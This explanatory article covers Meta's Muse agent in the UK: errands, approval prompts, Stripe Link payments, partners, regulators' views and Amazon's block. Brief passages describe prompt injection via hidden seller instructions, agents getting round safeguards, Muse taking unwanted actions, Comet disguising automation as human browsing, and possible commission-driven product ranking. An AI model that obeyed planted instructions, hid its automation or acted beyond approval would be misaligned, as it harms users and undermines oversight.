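# Meta's Muse agent in the UK: the errands it was launched to do, payment through Stripe's Link, and approval prompts

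## What Muse is and what became available in the UK

Muse is the personal AI agent of Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to take actions, such as filling in a form or sending an email. If someone wants a cheap train to Leeds, a chatbot can only give advice on when to travel, while an agent can open the ticket site, find the fare, fill in the passenger's name and ask for approval before paying.

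Meta opened Muse to adults in the UK on 24 November 2026, three days before Black Friday. In its launch post, quoted in *Meta expands Muse to the U.K.* (Hutchinson, 2026), the company promotes the agent for four errands: doing the Christmas shopping, searching for a cheaper energy deal, sorting the school calendar, and turning saved travel Reels (Meta's short videos) into a holiday itinerary. *Meta's AI agent Muse launches in the UK* (Clifton, 2026) calls it the first AI agent product launched by a Big Tech company in the country. According to TechRadar's *'Privacy must be built into consumer-facing agentic products'*, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), for data protection, and the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), for consumer law, worked with Meta on the release.

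The argument over whether to give Muse such errands depends on whether it finishes them, what protects the buyer when it pays, and whether approval prompts really leave the user in control.

### How Muse carries out an errand

A person starts an errand by telling Muse in a chat what they want done, much as they would message a friend. Muse Spark, the Meta AI model that powers the agent, turns the request into a plan. The name Muse refers to the whole product, including the chat, memory, browser and settings for what the agent may do.

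The work then takes place on the Muse Secure VM. *Introducing Muse*, Meta's post for the US launch, describes this as a dedicated computer in the cloud with its own browser. A VM, or virtual machine, is a computer that exists in software. It shares a data centre's hardware with others but runs separately from them. Each person's Muse has its own VM, which also holds that person's data and logins. TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop* adds that the VM has a file system and a terminal (a window for running commands). With these, Muse can build things such as a PDF, a web page or an interactive spending tracker, as well as click through websites.

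None of this depends on the person's phone, so Muse keeps working after the app is closed. GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) gives the example of a shopper who asks Muse to look for a gift and closes the app while Muse continues comparing options. Muse must then get the shopper's approval at checkout. GeekRadar reports that Meta requires a separate approval for each purchase, even if the shopper has already connected the store and saved a payment method.

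An approval prompt is a message in which Muse asks the user to allow or refuse a particular action. According to Retail Times' *Customers can now shop at Argos with Meta Muse* (2026), the user approves before the agent "spends, sends or shares", so Muse should ask before emailing someone or sharing a document, as well as before making a purchase. Sentinel, a separate checking agent on the same virtual machine, can block an outgoing action or send it to the user for approval. Muse searches and compares products before the checkout prompt appears, so it may already have chosen which shops to look in and which products to leave out.

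If the user agrees to a purchase, Muse can pay through Link, a consumer wallet from the payments company Stripe. Link gives Muse a virtual card, whose number charges the user's real card without revealing its details. At supported stores, Muse can instead use Shop Pay, Shopify's service for storing shoppers' checkout details.

Muse also keeps a memory between errands. Meta's examples include making a grocery list from a recipe Reel the user saved on Instagram, and recalling friends' dietary restrictions before sending dinner invitations. Muse can make unprompted suggestions based on details the user mentioned only once, and the user can tell it to forget particular things. Meta says that it does not share conversations or data on the virtual machine with its advertising systems, and that people can opt out of having their interactions train its AI models. In September it also promised a Muse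 Confidential VM for later in the year, which would encrypt the whole machine with a key that only the user holds, so that Meta could not read the contents. This implies that the ordinary Secure VM does not offer the same protection against access by Meta.

An agent that reads web pages and emails is exposed to prompt injection, in which someone plants text that the agent mistakes for an instruction. A dishonest seller might, for instance, hide an instruction to ignore cheaper offers in a product listing. This attack has no close equivalent for a human shopper, who would not see the instruction or would ignore it. An agent receives both its owner's request and the listing as text, and has to work out which to follow.

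### Connected accounts and websites that Muse only browses

Muse reaches other companies' services through connected accounts or public websites, which give it very different amounts of information. A connected account is one, such as email or a shop login, that the user has given Muse permission to use. According to the launch post that Hutchinson quotes, a person can connect an account with some UK partners "so Muse can reorder your usual shop or pull up a booking". With others, Muse navigates the public website.

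To reorder the usual weekly shop, Muse needs the user's order history, which sits behind a login. On a site it browses without logging in, it can see only the products, prices and delivery terms shown to any visitor. It can still assemble a basket, but only from what the user has told it or what it remembers.

Muse may also be working inside someone's account when it uses an ordinary website. tbreak, describing the US version, reports that Muse works across connected apps such as email, calendars, fitness services, smart-home tools, shopping and music. When a service has no public API (an official way for other programs to connect to it), Muse uses the browser instead, and the user supplies the login details. Meta says that passwords, including those a person types into the agent's browser, go into secure storage, where Muse can use them without seeing them.

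Users choose whether Muse can only read email or send it too. GeekRadar reports that connecting a shop, giving Muse access to an inbox and authorising a purchase each need separate permission.

Meta and the general retailer Argos are linking Muse to the shop's catalogue, which holds over 150,000 products. Retail Times gives sample requests: which television suits a particular room and budget, everything a child needs for starting school, and Christmas presents within a set price range. Muse searches the Argos website, and the customer approves any purchase. Customers can disconnect Argos in the Muse settings.

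### Launch dates, terms and price

ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026) reported that Muse launched first in the United States, on 8 September 2026, for people aged 18 and over. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that Muse had been in development for a long time and that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had presented it as a key next step for the company. Muse quickly rose to the top of the US app store charts, according to *Meta Launches Its Muse AI Agent in the UK* (Faisal, 2026), and Meta then launched it in Canada, Mexico, Japan, Singapore and Australia, where it became available only a week before the UK.

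Muse launched in the UK on 24 November, eleven weeks after its US launch. The EU launch followed two weeks later, with Meta's announcement, *Meet Muse* (2026), dated 7 December. The EU terms described in Faisal's *Meta Launches Its Muse AI Agent Across the EU* (2026) closely resemble the British ones.

Muse had passed 11 million users in the US and Canada by 9 November, according to *Meta to launch Muse AI assistant in UK within weeks* (Ingham, 2026). That is about 3% of the two countries' combined population after two months. The figure doesn't show how many errands people gave Muse or how those errands ended. The closest figure for Britain comes from Shruti Dube, Meta's UK country director, who said that "millions of Brits will now have access", which is not a count of actual users.

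In the UK, Muse is open to anyone aged 18 or over. It runs on iOS and Android, on the web at muse.ai and inside WhatsApp, and Meta plans to bring it to its AI glasses in the coming months. Users can give their agent a name, a look and a personality, and pick from hundreds of voices, some with British accents. They can also set up spaces for a particular purpose, such as a weekly family planner or a tracker for holiday savings.

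The basic service costs nothing. Meta says Muse is free for most of what people need, with subscriptions for those who want to do more, which leaves unclear how many errands a month the free version allows. Faisal mentions the subscriptions in reporting the UK launch but gives no price in pounds. The published prices are American. TechRepublic lists a Power plan at $20 a month and a Maximum plan at $100, and reports that Meta expects most people to stay on the free tier. These prices are at best a rough guide for British users, because UK consumer prices include VAT, American list prices usually leave out sales tax, and companies often set round local prices instead of converting.

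### The UK partners

Meta launched Muse in the UK with British retailers and travel companies taking part, but press accounts differ on how many. Hutchinson names eight retailers "and more". Faisal gives the longest list, with fifteen names.

| Kind of business | UK partners at launch |
|---|---|
| Food and general retail | Marks & Spencer, Sainsbury's, Ocado Retail, Argos |
| Fashion and sportswear | ASOS, Debenhams Group, JD Sports |
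| Electronics | Currys |
| Beauty and nutrition | LOOKFANTASTIC, Cult Beauty, MyProtein |
| Travel and parking | Trainline, easyJet, Jet2, JustPark |

Fifteen is the figure to use for the number of partners, and the other counts can be reconciled with it. Eleven of the fifteen are retailers. The other four are Trainline, which sells rail tickets; the airlines easyJet and Jet2; and JustPark, a service for booking parking spaces. Hutchinson's eight are the retailers without the three beauty and nutrition brands. The count of fourteen retail and travel partners may leave out JustPark, which is neither a shop nor quite a travel company, but this is a guess.

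Muse also connects with international services, including Spotify and the restaurant-booking site OpenTable, and Meta says PayPal is coming. Muse has a browser, so it can also open websites that are not on the list. A partnership gives some assurance that the shop wants the agent there, and some partners also offer the option of connecting an account. Meta does not specify in the launch post's general wording which partners offer that option and which have only agreed to let Muse navigate their sites.

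The list covers the four promoted errands unevenly. Eleven of the fifteen entries are retailers, which can be used for Christmas shopping, and the list also includes trains, flights and parking for a holiday itinerary. It has no energy suppliers, price-comparison sites or services connected with schools, so for the energy and school errands Muse has to rely on ordinary websites and the user's own email and calendar.

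## The case for handing errands to Muse

Meta's case for Muse starts with the time and attention that household jobs take. In its US launch post, Meta promises people an agent that takes tasks "off their plate", keeps working after they close the app, and has only the access they choose to give it.

### Time, money and control

Working in the background matters most to the argument, because an errand can then take hours without taking up hours of a person's time. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Silicon Santa and the art of outsourcing Christmas shopping* (2026) describes a shopper who, at 11pm and with 40 browser tabs open, needs a present for an uncle who likes woodworking and bad puns. It must cost under €50 including postage and arrive by Christmas Eve. The shopper types this out for the agent, goes to bed and looks at the result over breakfast, so it hardly matters whether the search took twenty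 minutes or four hours.

Meta also argues that Muse gets people better results, such as a higher price for a car or a lower bill. This is plausible because many people stay on a poor deal when looking for a better one seems like more trouble than it is worth. If a household could save £60 a year by changing its energy tariff, but finding the right one would take an evening, it may reasonably not bother. If an agent does the search and the household only spends ten minutes reading the result, switching becomes worthwhile.

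Neil Saunders, a retail analyst at GlobalData Retail, expects agents to spread for a similar reason. In CBS News' *Meta's Muse personal agent is a hit*, he predicts that more shoppers will use them for cumbersome jobs such as comparing deals across sites and finding products, though he wouldn't call Muse's popularity a tipping point.

Handing over a job usually means losing some say in how it gets done, but Meta says Muse users can set limits in advance and check on the agent at any time. According to Axios, a person can restrict a permission to one task, service or transaction, or to a set period. For example, a parent might give Muse access to an inbox for the autumn term only. The user can see the agent's browser, and Muse provides a full record of its past and planned actions. Dube, Meta's UK country director, also presented Muse as an agent that people control, according to AiSeek's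 *Meta brings Muse to the UK* (2026).

Meta's leaders see errands as a first step in a much larger plan. In August, a month before the US launch, Mark Zuckerberg published an essay on "personal superintelligence", his term for an agent that works "24/7 on your behalf". Writing in Fortune, Osmonbekov (2026) contrasts the essay's domestic vision, which includes help with sleep, weight training and baking, with the agents other AI companies were releasing to automate office work. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, told Axios that the full aim is to help people reach their goals and build things they otherwise never would have.

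Wang also said that subscriptions help cover the computing costs of heavy users. Muse carries no advertising, though Meta is exploring ways to earn money from commerce. The free tier strengthens the case considerably because few households can afford a human assistant. An agent that did even a modest part of that job for free would reach people who have never had one.

### Why the four errands suit the argument

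The errands that Meta promotes in Britain suit an agent partly because they recur. Christmas comes every year, fixed energy tariffs run out, and schools send out dates all year round. Someone who tells Muse their children's clothes sizes once may not have to do it again, because the agent stores them. Holidays are less regular, but people can save travel Reels for months without planning anything.

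The work is also spread across many websites and messages. Finding a present for a nephew might mean checking Argos, JD Sports and a toy shop's website. School dates arrive in emails, attachments and newsletters, and acting on a holiday idea from a Reel means booking a flight, a place to stay and parking. Each step is easy, but keeping track of all the details is tiring. Software with its own browser and access to an inbox is well suited to tracking them.

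People can also usually check the result faster than they could have produced it. A basket shows prices, a tariff comparison gives a yearly cost, and an itinerary takes a few minutes to read. This matters because delegating saves time only if explaining the errand, checking the result and fixing any mistakes takes less time than doing the errand.

For some of these errands, though, checking the result won't show what Muse left out. A parent can see that Muse has put the school concert on the right day, but won't notice a missing teacher-training day, when pupils stay at home, without going back through the emails. Similarly, a shopper doesn't see the products that Muse left out.

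Faisal remarks on the Christmas timing, and late November is an obvious time to offer shopping help, but Meta's country-by-country rollout may explain the date just as well.

### What Stripe and the retailers gain

In its announcement of the US partnership, Stripe argues that agents can now do quite complex tasks but still struggle to buy things, because online shops are designed for people who browse, compare prices, enter card numbers and click through checkout pages. An agent that finds the right present but can't pay for it saves its user little work. Stripe's solution is Link, a wallet with more than 300 million users worldwide. Muse can use Link to check out directly with the more than one million businesses that accept it, and can use a virtual card elsewhere.

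Stripe also argues that Link benefits shops by raising conversion and authorisation rates, meaning that more shoppers who reach the checkout go on to pay and more of their payments go through. The announcement gives no figures for either rate and doesn't separate purchases by agents from purchases by people. Jay Shah, Stripe's business lead for Link, says the company is "building the infrastructure that lets agents buy from businesses". Link's wallet also helps power payments for two other agents, Grok Bot and Instinct, so Stripe can profit from agent shopping even if people prefer a competitor to Muse.

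Muse gives retailers what Business Quarter's *Meta brings agentic commerce to Britain* (2026) describes as a new channel through which people can discover products, compare offers and complete purchases. Retailers that stay out take a risk. If customers start asking an agent for a television instead of using a search engine, a shop whose website the agent can't use drops out of the comparison before any person has seen it. Grocers may have a further reason to join, since a customer who lets Muse reorder the usual shop each week is less likely to check other supermarkets' prices.

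Some companies have decided not to allow automated agents. Axios reports that the restaurant-booking service Resy has said it will delete the accounts of people who use them. Its competitor OpenTable connects with Muse.

### What reviewers handed over

Eli Tan of The New York Times used Muse nonstop for two weeks in September. In *I Gave My Life Over to Meta's A.I. Agent*, Tan (2026) describes connecting bank accounts and email to the agent, then giving it dozens of everyday tasks, including ordering groceries, scheduling meetings and setting fantasy football line-ups. Muse also booked dinner reservations and made a podcast.

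In the review's opening example, Muse phoned Tan's dental insurer, gave the member ID, answered a security question and waited on hold. Ten minutes after placing the call, it put Tan through to a representative. This saved Tan only ten minutes, but many people put off calls like this for weeks. The call resembles the household admin on Meta's British list, since dealing with an energy supplier can also involve account numbers, security questions and queues.

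The Week's *Muse* (2026) quotes more of Tan's review. Tan also gave Muse access to Gmail, Google Docs, Google Sheets, Ticketmaster and OpenTable, and watched it move around websites in a tiny browser window. Muse would not buy anything without checking first. After the two weeks, Tan called it the most useful AI app they had ever used.

Tan lists delegated tasks, but Lance Ulanoff considers proactivity Muse's defining feature, because the agent is always running and looking for things he may have forgotten. In TechRadar's *I gave Muse access to my personal data*, he admits to some trepidation about handing over the data, but describes letting the agent, which he named Charlie, look through his inbox. It found an important message that he had missed and drafted a reply, which they edited together before Muse sent it. It also helped with work and holiday planning.

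This strengthens Meta's argument. An agent that only followed instructions would not have helped Ulanoff, because nobody can ask an agent to answer an email they don't know about. It also wouldn't help a parent who overlooks a message about a school trip.

Other reviewers came to Muse as sceptics. Siegler (2026), in *Meta's Amusing Muse*, calls it "pretty great" after months of mocking the company, and credits the product more than the AI model behind it, since many good models now exist. Radochia (2026), in *I tried Meta Muse for a week*, had been slow to see the benefits of AI and liked that Muse puts new users at ease, since they don't face a blank page or have to study how to write prompts. Tom's Guide's *I used Muse to automate 10 tasks, from reminders to trip alerts* is just as enthusiastic. The Week reports that even Reece Rogers of Wired, who suspected that Muse was meant more to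 collect data than to help, found its browsing "genuinely impressive".

Siegler doubted whether Meta could keep people using Muse once the novelty wore off. There is a little evidence that it can. More than five weeks after the first review, Radochia (2026) compared Muse with OpenAI's competing agent in *I tried Meta Muse and ChatGPT Dots* and decided to stay with Muse, at least for now.

These reviews are good evidence that Muse can do useful work, but much weaker evidence of how often it fails. Tan, Ulanoff, Siegler and Radochia all wrote before the UK launch, so their results don't show how well Muse works with British shops, energy suppliers or schools. Technology writers testing an agent also watch it more closely than a parent who has closed the app, and the time saving Meta promises depends on people being able to close it.

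### The facts the case depends on

The overnight search saves time only if Muse finishes the errand. If Muse stops at a login page, the shopper still has 40 tabs to go through in the morning. A plausible but wrong result may be worse, because the shopper has to find the mistake before starting again.

Buyers need their card number kept secret, but they also need a way to get their money back if Muse orders the wrong size or the parcel never arrives. Meta cites Link's purchase protections, which it announced with the US launch, so British buyers need to know whether they get the same cover.

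Approval also has to be a deliberate decision. Meta's executives told Axios that people who have to approve every small action can start approving by reflex. Muse therefore lets lower-risk tasks go ahead if the user has already authorised them, and keeps its prompts for more sensitive actions. This compromise is sensible, but it makes each remaining prompt more important. A tired shopper who approves the uncle's present has controlled the purchase only if the prompt showed the item, the full price and the delivery date, and the shopper read it.

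## The case for caution: regulators, Amazon and consumer advocates

British regulators accept that agents could save people time, and they have not tried to keep Muse out of the country. Their caution is mostly about what Meta must tell users and who bears the cost when an errand goes wrong. Amazon has gone further and blocked the agent from its shop.

The ICO, the CMA, the communications regulator Ofcom and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises financial firms, have prepared for agents together through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). The DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), published on 30 October, sets out how existing law applies to personal AI agents. Ingham quotes the regulators' warning that agents could "amplify and accelerate risks and introduce new ones", including fraud, misleading recommendations and the sharing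 of personal information in ways users don't expect.

The four also wrote to ministers, including the Chancellor, eight days before Muse's UK launch (DRCF, 2026). In *Latest Agentic Score*, Loosemore (2026) quotes their complaint that firms' engagement "has not been consistently early or open". The passage doesn't name Meta and adds that some firms had come forward early.

### The ICO on personal data and mistakes

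In the ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026), its chief executive, Paul Arnold, says agentic AI has significant potential to benefit people, but companies must build privacy into it from the start. Before the launch, the ICO told Meta that users "and the wider public" must be able to understand and control how Muse uses their personal data.

Muse also affects people who don't use it, because an inbox contains other people's information. A parent who connects an email account so that Muse can find school dates also gives it access to messages from teachers and other parents. Those people haven't agreed to Meta's terms, and Muse's approval prompts go only to the account's owner.

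UK data protection law also requires the personal data a company uses to be "adequate, relevant, and limited to what is necessary" for a stated purpose. According to Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection*, the ICO recognises that it is harder to tell what is necessary when nobody knows in advance what an agent will do. The test is fairly easy to apply to a single errand. Finding the date of a school concert, for example, requires the school's emails but not the bank's. But Muse is also meant to find things its user has overlooked, and almost any message might be relevant to that.

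Meta responds that users decide what Muse can access and for how long. These limits are useful, but permission to read an inbox for a week may still expose years of messages.

Meta has also committed to what Arnold calls a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme, so that the ICO can scrutinise the technology, the user experience and feedback as Muse develops. Arnold doesn't say what Meta will report, how often, or whether the public will see any of it. Meta's legal duties still apply, and the ICO can still investigate and fine the company.

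The ICO had been paying closer attention to agents since October. Heaton (2026), in *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*, reports that the regulator contacted several developers after hearing of agents that got round safeguards. Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said that autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance", a line that Stan (2026), in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*, also quotes. The ICO asked for evidence on agents and data protection by 20 November. Muse opened in Britain four days after that deadline, before the ICO could have turned the replies into guidance.

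On launch day the ICO and CMA also published joint advice for anyone thinking of using an agent. The CMA (2026) included it in its statement on Muse. The regulators warn that agents can make mistakes, which "can be magnified if the agent is acting autonomously".

Suppose Muse misreads the last day of term as 17 December instead of 18 December. A parent who makes that mistake on paper may well spot it when someone mentions the date. With access to email and a calendar, Muse could add the wrong date, send it to the grandparents and look for train tickets for the following morning before the parent opens the app. Muse should ask before sending the message or buying the tickets, but both prompts would look reasonable to someone who believed the date. Meta's staff have reported Muse taking actions they did not want.

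The regulators therefore advise people to look for the settings that control when an agent needs approval, and to check whether each permission covers one task or continues afterwards. They add that users can start with the most limited mode. This advice is sensible, but checking the settings first takes time, which works against Meta's promise of convenience.

### Meta's promises on advertising and training data

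Meta makes most of its money from advertising, so people have good reason to ask what it will do with the inbox and shopping data that Muse can access. Meta has promised to keep Muse data out of its advertising systems, but it uses the data to train AI unless users opt out.

Campaigners have already fought Meta over opt-outs in Britain. In June 2024, at the ICO's request, the company paused a plan to train AI on Facebook and Instagram users' data. That September, the ICO (2024) reported that Meta would go ahead after making it simpler for users to object and giving them longer to do so. *ICO fails UK Meta users*, by the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, attacked that outcome. The group had asked for a legally binding order to stop the training unless Meta obtained valid opt-in consent.

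The difference matters because many people never change a default setting. Under an opt-out system, Meta can train on those people's interactions, which it could not do under an opt-in system. Muse users who care about this may want to find the setting before they connect an inbox.

Meta has also changed its advertising practices under pressure. The ICO (2025) welcomed Meta's decision to ask UK users for consent before targeting them with adverts based on their personal information. Meta had previously included this targeting in the standard terms for Facebook and Instagram, which the ICO considered contrary to UK law. The regulator can therefore get Meta to change course, but in this case the practice was already long established. Meta can also move quickly when the public objects. CMS's *Meta's Muse image rollout shows why transparency matters in AI* (2026) describes how Meta launched Muse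 Image, a separate image generator, in July and announced three days later that it was discontinuing the feature after criticism of its use of public posts.

The advertising promise is valuable if Meta keeps it, but it covers only data that Muse holds. Many online shops send Meta records of purchases to measure how well their adverts work. Even if Meta keeps the agent's data separate, its advertising business might learn from such a shop that Muse bought trainers there, just as it might if the customer had placed the order themselves.

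### The CMA on Muse's terms and marketing

The CMA is concerned that the company supplying an agent always knows far more than its customers about how the product works and where it fails. In guidance published earlier in the year, the CMA explains that agents fall under the same consumer law as any other product. In its launch statement, it says this means companies like Meta must explain an agent's risks and limits when people sign up, and give them the right information at the right time while they use it. Users must be able to control the agent easily and understand how each choice will affect what it does.

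The CMA also expects the marketing, the terms and the agent's behaviour to match. In its launch post, as quoted by Hutchinson, Meta promises that "Muse can get it done for you" when describing the four errands. If Muse regularly failed at one of them, Meta could have a problem under consumer law. It would also be risky for Meta to advertise an agent that handles purchases while using the small print to make customers responsible for everything it gets wrong. The CMA says that terms should contain no surprises about "where responsibility lies if something goes wrong".

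Meta changed Muse's UK terms before the launch. The CMA had spent several weeks in talks with the company, partly about how the terms reflected consumers' statutory rights, and says the changes made them "fairer for consumers". It doesn't identify the changed clauses or print the old wording beside the new, and Radar Digital's *Meta Muse arrives in the UK after changes required by the CMA* (2026) also notes the lack of detail. The CMA says the changes followed its engagement with Meta and doesn't mention a formal order, although Radar Digital's headline calls them "required".

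The subject of the talks suggests what may have changed. Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, a term is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance between the two sides' rights and obligations, to the consumer's detriment. An unfair term does not bind the consumer. A clause that denied all responsibility for an agent's mistakes would be an obvious candidate for revision, but this is a guess. The CMA says that the revised terms are fairer than before and that discussions continue, but it has not declared them fair in every respect.

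Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, the CMA can decide that a company has broken consumer law and fine it up to 10% of worldwide turnover without first going to court. Cochrane (2026), in *Direct consumer enforcement*, counts 20 investigations since the regime began. Between April and mid-October 2026, the CMA imposed more than £11.8 million in fines and ordered over £2.3 million in redress. Trainline, a Muse partner, is one of the companies under investigation, though the case concerns Trainline's own conduct and an open investigation is not a finding against it.

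For now the CMA is watching how Muse works in practice, and says it "will not hesitate to act" if it has concerns. It has set up an online form where people can describe their experiences with Muse and other agents. The form is for gathering information, so someone whose agent buys the wrong thing would still need to seek a refund separately.

### The FCA on agents that move money

On launch day the FCA also published its position, *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which is addressed to technology companies and social media platforms as well as banks. According to Stan (2026), in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence*, the important change comes when an agent goes from giving information to acting, for example by starting transactions, moving money or arranging borrowing. The company behind it must then work out which of those activities need FCA authorisation,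 and calling itself a technology provider doesn't exempt it.

Authorisation matters to users because it brings a company under rules on how it treats customers and handles complaints. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) lists payment services, credit broking and financial advice among the activities that may require it. The FCA says that some agents will need authorisation at launch and that others may come to need it later. Albu doesn't mention Muse, which leaves open whether Meta needs authorisation for anything the agent now does. Stripe can provide the wallet for a Muse purchase. Helping someone find a television is also very different from arranging the loan to pay for it, though an agent with a general brief could do both in a single conversation.

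Albu reports that the FCA also wants regulated firms that receive an agent's instructions to work out how they will know they are dealing with an agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent is allowed to do. Firms should also consider whether to accept payments that an agent instructs, or payments from a wallet that an agent controls, and what liabilities they would take on by doing so.

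A bank normally checks that the customer is the one making the payment. But a customer may approve a £40 present and the agent may then try to buy something else, through a mistake or a planted instruction. The bank could correctly identify the customer and the card and still process a purchase the customer didn't want. To catch this, it would also need to know the limits of what the customer approved.

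These rules are unfinished. In October, PYMNTS's *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026) reported that the FCA planned a framework covering agent identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution. *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports that on 30 November, six days after Muse arrived, the FCA set out examples of good and poor practice and said that agents need clear limits to protect consumers. Meta's limits on permissions and its separate approval for each purchase are broadly what the FCA wants, provided they work reliably.

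### Amazon's block on Muse

Amazon has blocked Muse from its shop, citing data security. An agent that logs in as a customer can reach that person's addresses, order history and stored payment methods. If a planted instruction misleads the agent, Amazon may see only a valid login and an ordinary-looking order, and may then have to deal with the complaint.

Meta's safeguards here are approval prompts and storage that hides passwords from Muse. Hiding a password makes it harder for the agent to leak, but protects the rest of the account less, because an agent that is already logged in can read the order history without the password.

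Critics also see a commercial motive. Amazon earns tens of billions of dollars a year from advertising, much of it from sellers who pay to appear prominently in its search results. Those placements are worth less if software does the searching. An agent can also compare Amazon's prices with other retailers', while a person who starts on Amazon may never leave. Amazon also has its own shopping agents. In 2025 it began testing Buy for Me, which buys products from other companies' websites while the customer stays in Amazon's app. Some small retailers later complained that Amazon had listed their goods without asking.

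The security concern may still be valid, even if Amazon also profits from the decision. But Buy for Me suggests that Amazon accepts, in principle, software completing a purchase on someone's behalf, and that it cares a great deal about whose software it is.

Amazon had acted against other companies' agents before Muse existed. In November 2025 it sued Perplexity, an AI search company whose Comet browser can shop for its user. Amazon alleged that Comet entered customers' accounts and disguised its automated activity as human browsing. Perplexity replied that an agent working for a customer should have the same access as the customer, and accused Amazon of bullying a competitor. In March 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary injunction pending trial, but an appeals court put it on hold later that month.

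The judge distinguished the customer's permission, which Comet had, from Amazon's, which on the evidence so far it did not have. By that reasoning, a Muse user couldn't give the agent access to a shop that refuses it, however carefully they set its permissions. The case is American, so it doesn't settle the law in Britain.

When Muse tells a British shopper the cheapest price it found, the comparison may leave out Amazon, one of the country's biggest online shops. It is worth checking Amazon separately before approving an expensive Christmas present.

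### Whose interests Muse serves when it chooses a product

An agent that picks products could favour the shops that benefit its maker. Ingham reports that Meta will take a fee based on the transactions Muse facilitates. The company had previously spoken only of exploring ways to earn money from commerce. In North America, a quarter of users say they shop with Muse, which makes shopping the commonest reason for using it. The research company Gartner forecasts that agents will complete a fifth of e-commerce transactions by 2030, so even a small cut could be worth a lot.

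Suppose two shops sell equally good kettles, one for £32 and the other for £30. If only the more expensive shop pays Meta a 5% commission, Meta earns £1.60 when Muse chooses the £32 kettle and nothing when Muse chooses the cheaper one. A shopper who gets the £32 kettle pays £2 more than necessary and probably never finds out. These figures are invented, and none of the regulators has accused Meta of ranking products this way.

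Charging every shop the same rate would remove Meta's reason to prefer one shop over another. Meta would still earn more when people bought something instead of nothing and, if the fee were a percentage, when they bought something more expensive. A fixed fee per order would remove the incentive to promote more expensive items, but not the incentive to encourage purchases.

Muse could also favour partners without anyone intending it. Argos is working with Meta to connect its range, whereas Muse may have to navigate an independent toy shop's unfamiliar website. If the toy shop's pages load slowly or its stock information is confusing, Muse may drop it and recommend Argos. A shopper would see much the same result as if Argos had paid for the recommendation.

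Meta's promises on advertising address the worry that Muse's data will influence the adverts people see on Facebook, but not the conflict of interest that arises if retailers' money influences what Muse recommends. Muse carries no advertising, but a commission can still move a product up a list without anyone calling it an advert. To answer this objection, Meta would need to say whether fees or partnerships affect which products Muse suggests, and let outsiders test the claim.

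Many familiar services have a similar conflict of interest. Price-comparison sites often earn commission, and search engines and Amazon sell prominent positions in their results. People still find these services useful. An agent, however, may return one basket instead of a page of results, which leaves the shopper less to compare and no obvious place for a "sponsored" label.

The CMA already says that companies must not mislead consumers or omit key information, and a commission that changed which kettle Muse recommended would seem to count as key information. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), on advertising in the age of AI agents, covers agents that act for consumers and calls for transparent and fair advertising. Until Meta explains how Muse ranks products, a shopper can ask it for several options with their full prices, including delivery, and then check one shop that isn't a partner.

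## How well Muse shops and plans trips

In published tests, Muse has been better at finding things than at buying or booking them. A BBC reporter who used it for a week before the UK launch lost about an hour on Amazon. Muse found train tickets but didn't book them through the reporter's usual app.

Amazon blocks Muse, which may well explain the lost hour. The train tickets are a more ordinary problem, since a traveller's usual app may hold their railcard and past bookings. A ticket that Muse finds elsewhere might cost more or end up in an app the traveller never opens.

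A shopping errand is finished only when the right item arrives on time, at a price the shopper agreed to. A traveller needs bookings as well as a plan. By that standard, Muse can do a lot of useful work and still leave the errand unfinished.

### Christmas shopping from the request to the return

For a gift errand, the user starts by telling Muse the recipient and the budget. In MoveTheNeedle.news's example, a shopper wants a present for an uncle who does woodworking and already has plenty of clamps. Muse can check a price limit, a deadline or a ban on clamps against a product page, but it can't check in the same way whether the uncle will like the present.

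MoveTheNeedle.news therefore recommends a more specific request that includes the delivery postcode, a firm deadline and an instruction to point out any item without a confirmed dispatch date. Details that nobody could guess from the hobby also help. If the uncle is making a jewellery box and grumbles that carpenter's pencils draw too thick a line for dovetail joints, Muse can look for a fine mechanical marking pencil. That would probably be a much better present, but the shopper has already had the idea, which for many people is the hardest part of choosing one.

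Muse can also suggest an errand itself. A promotional image in The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* shows it offering to order Halloween costumes. To do the same for Christmas presents, it would need to know whom the user buys for, from its memory or a connected account.

Next, Muse searches the shops. If the shopper has connected an account, Muse may be able to see what they bought last time, including sizes. This helps when buying an adult's jumper, but relying on it for a child's shoes is risky because last December's size is probably too small. Without a connected account, Muse sees what any visitor sees. GeekRadar points out that shoppers can't infer much from a familiar name on the partner list about how much of their history Muse can see.

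The shop may also control the search. In the US, according to MoveTheNeedle.news, Walmart opened its Black Friday range to Muse through what it calls an Agent Gateway. Walmart receives the shopper's request and returns matching products from its own catalogue, rather than letting Muse browse the website freely. This should make the search more dependable, but Walmart decides which products Muse can compare. Technical arrangements with British partners vary by retailer, so results from Argos and Currys may not have been produced in the same way.

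Muse can also look for second-hand presents, and Meta says it can haggle on Facebook Marketplace. An old hand plane might suit the uncle better than anything in a high-street shop. But a private seller may describe its condition badly or want the buyer to collect it, and neither problem is easy to spot from a listing.

Muse then has to compare the products it has found on more than their listed prices. A £34 jumper with £4.99 delivery costs £38.99, more than a £37 jumper with free delivery. A delivery pass or loyalty discount on a connected account could make the first jumper cheaper again. Sizes also differ between brands, and many shops give a firm delivery date only after the customer enters a postcode. To compare three shops properly, Muse may have to take each order almost to the checkout.

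Muse puts the chosen item in a basket, but most online shops don't reserve stock until the customer pays. If Muse fills the basket at 2am and the shopper looks at 8am, the chosen size may have sold out. Connecting a shop account can mean Muse doesn't need to ask for the delivery address, but the account's basket may already contain items added by someone else in the family.

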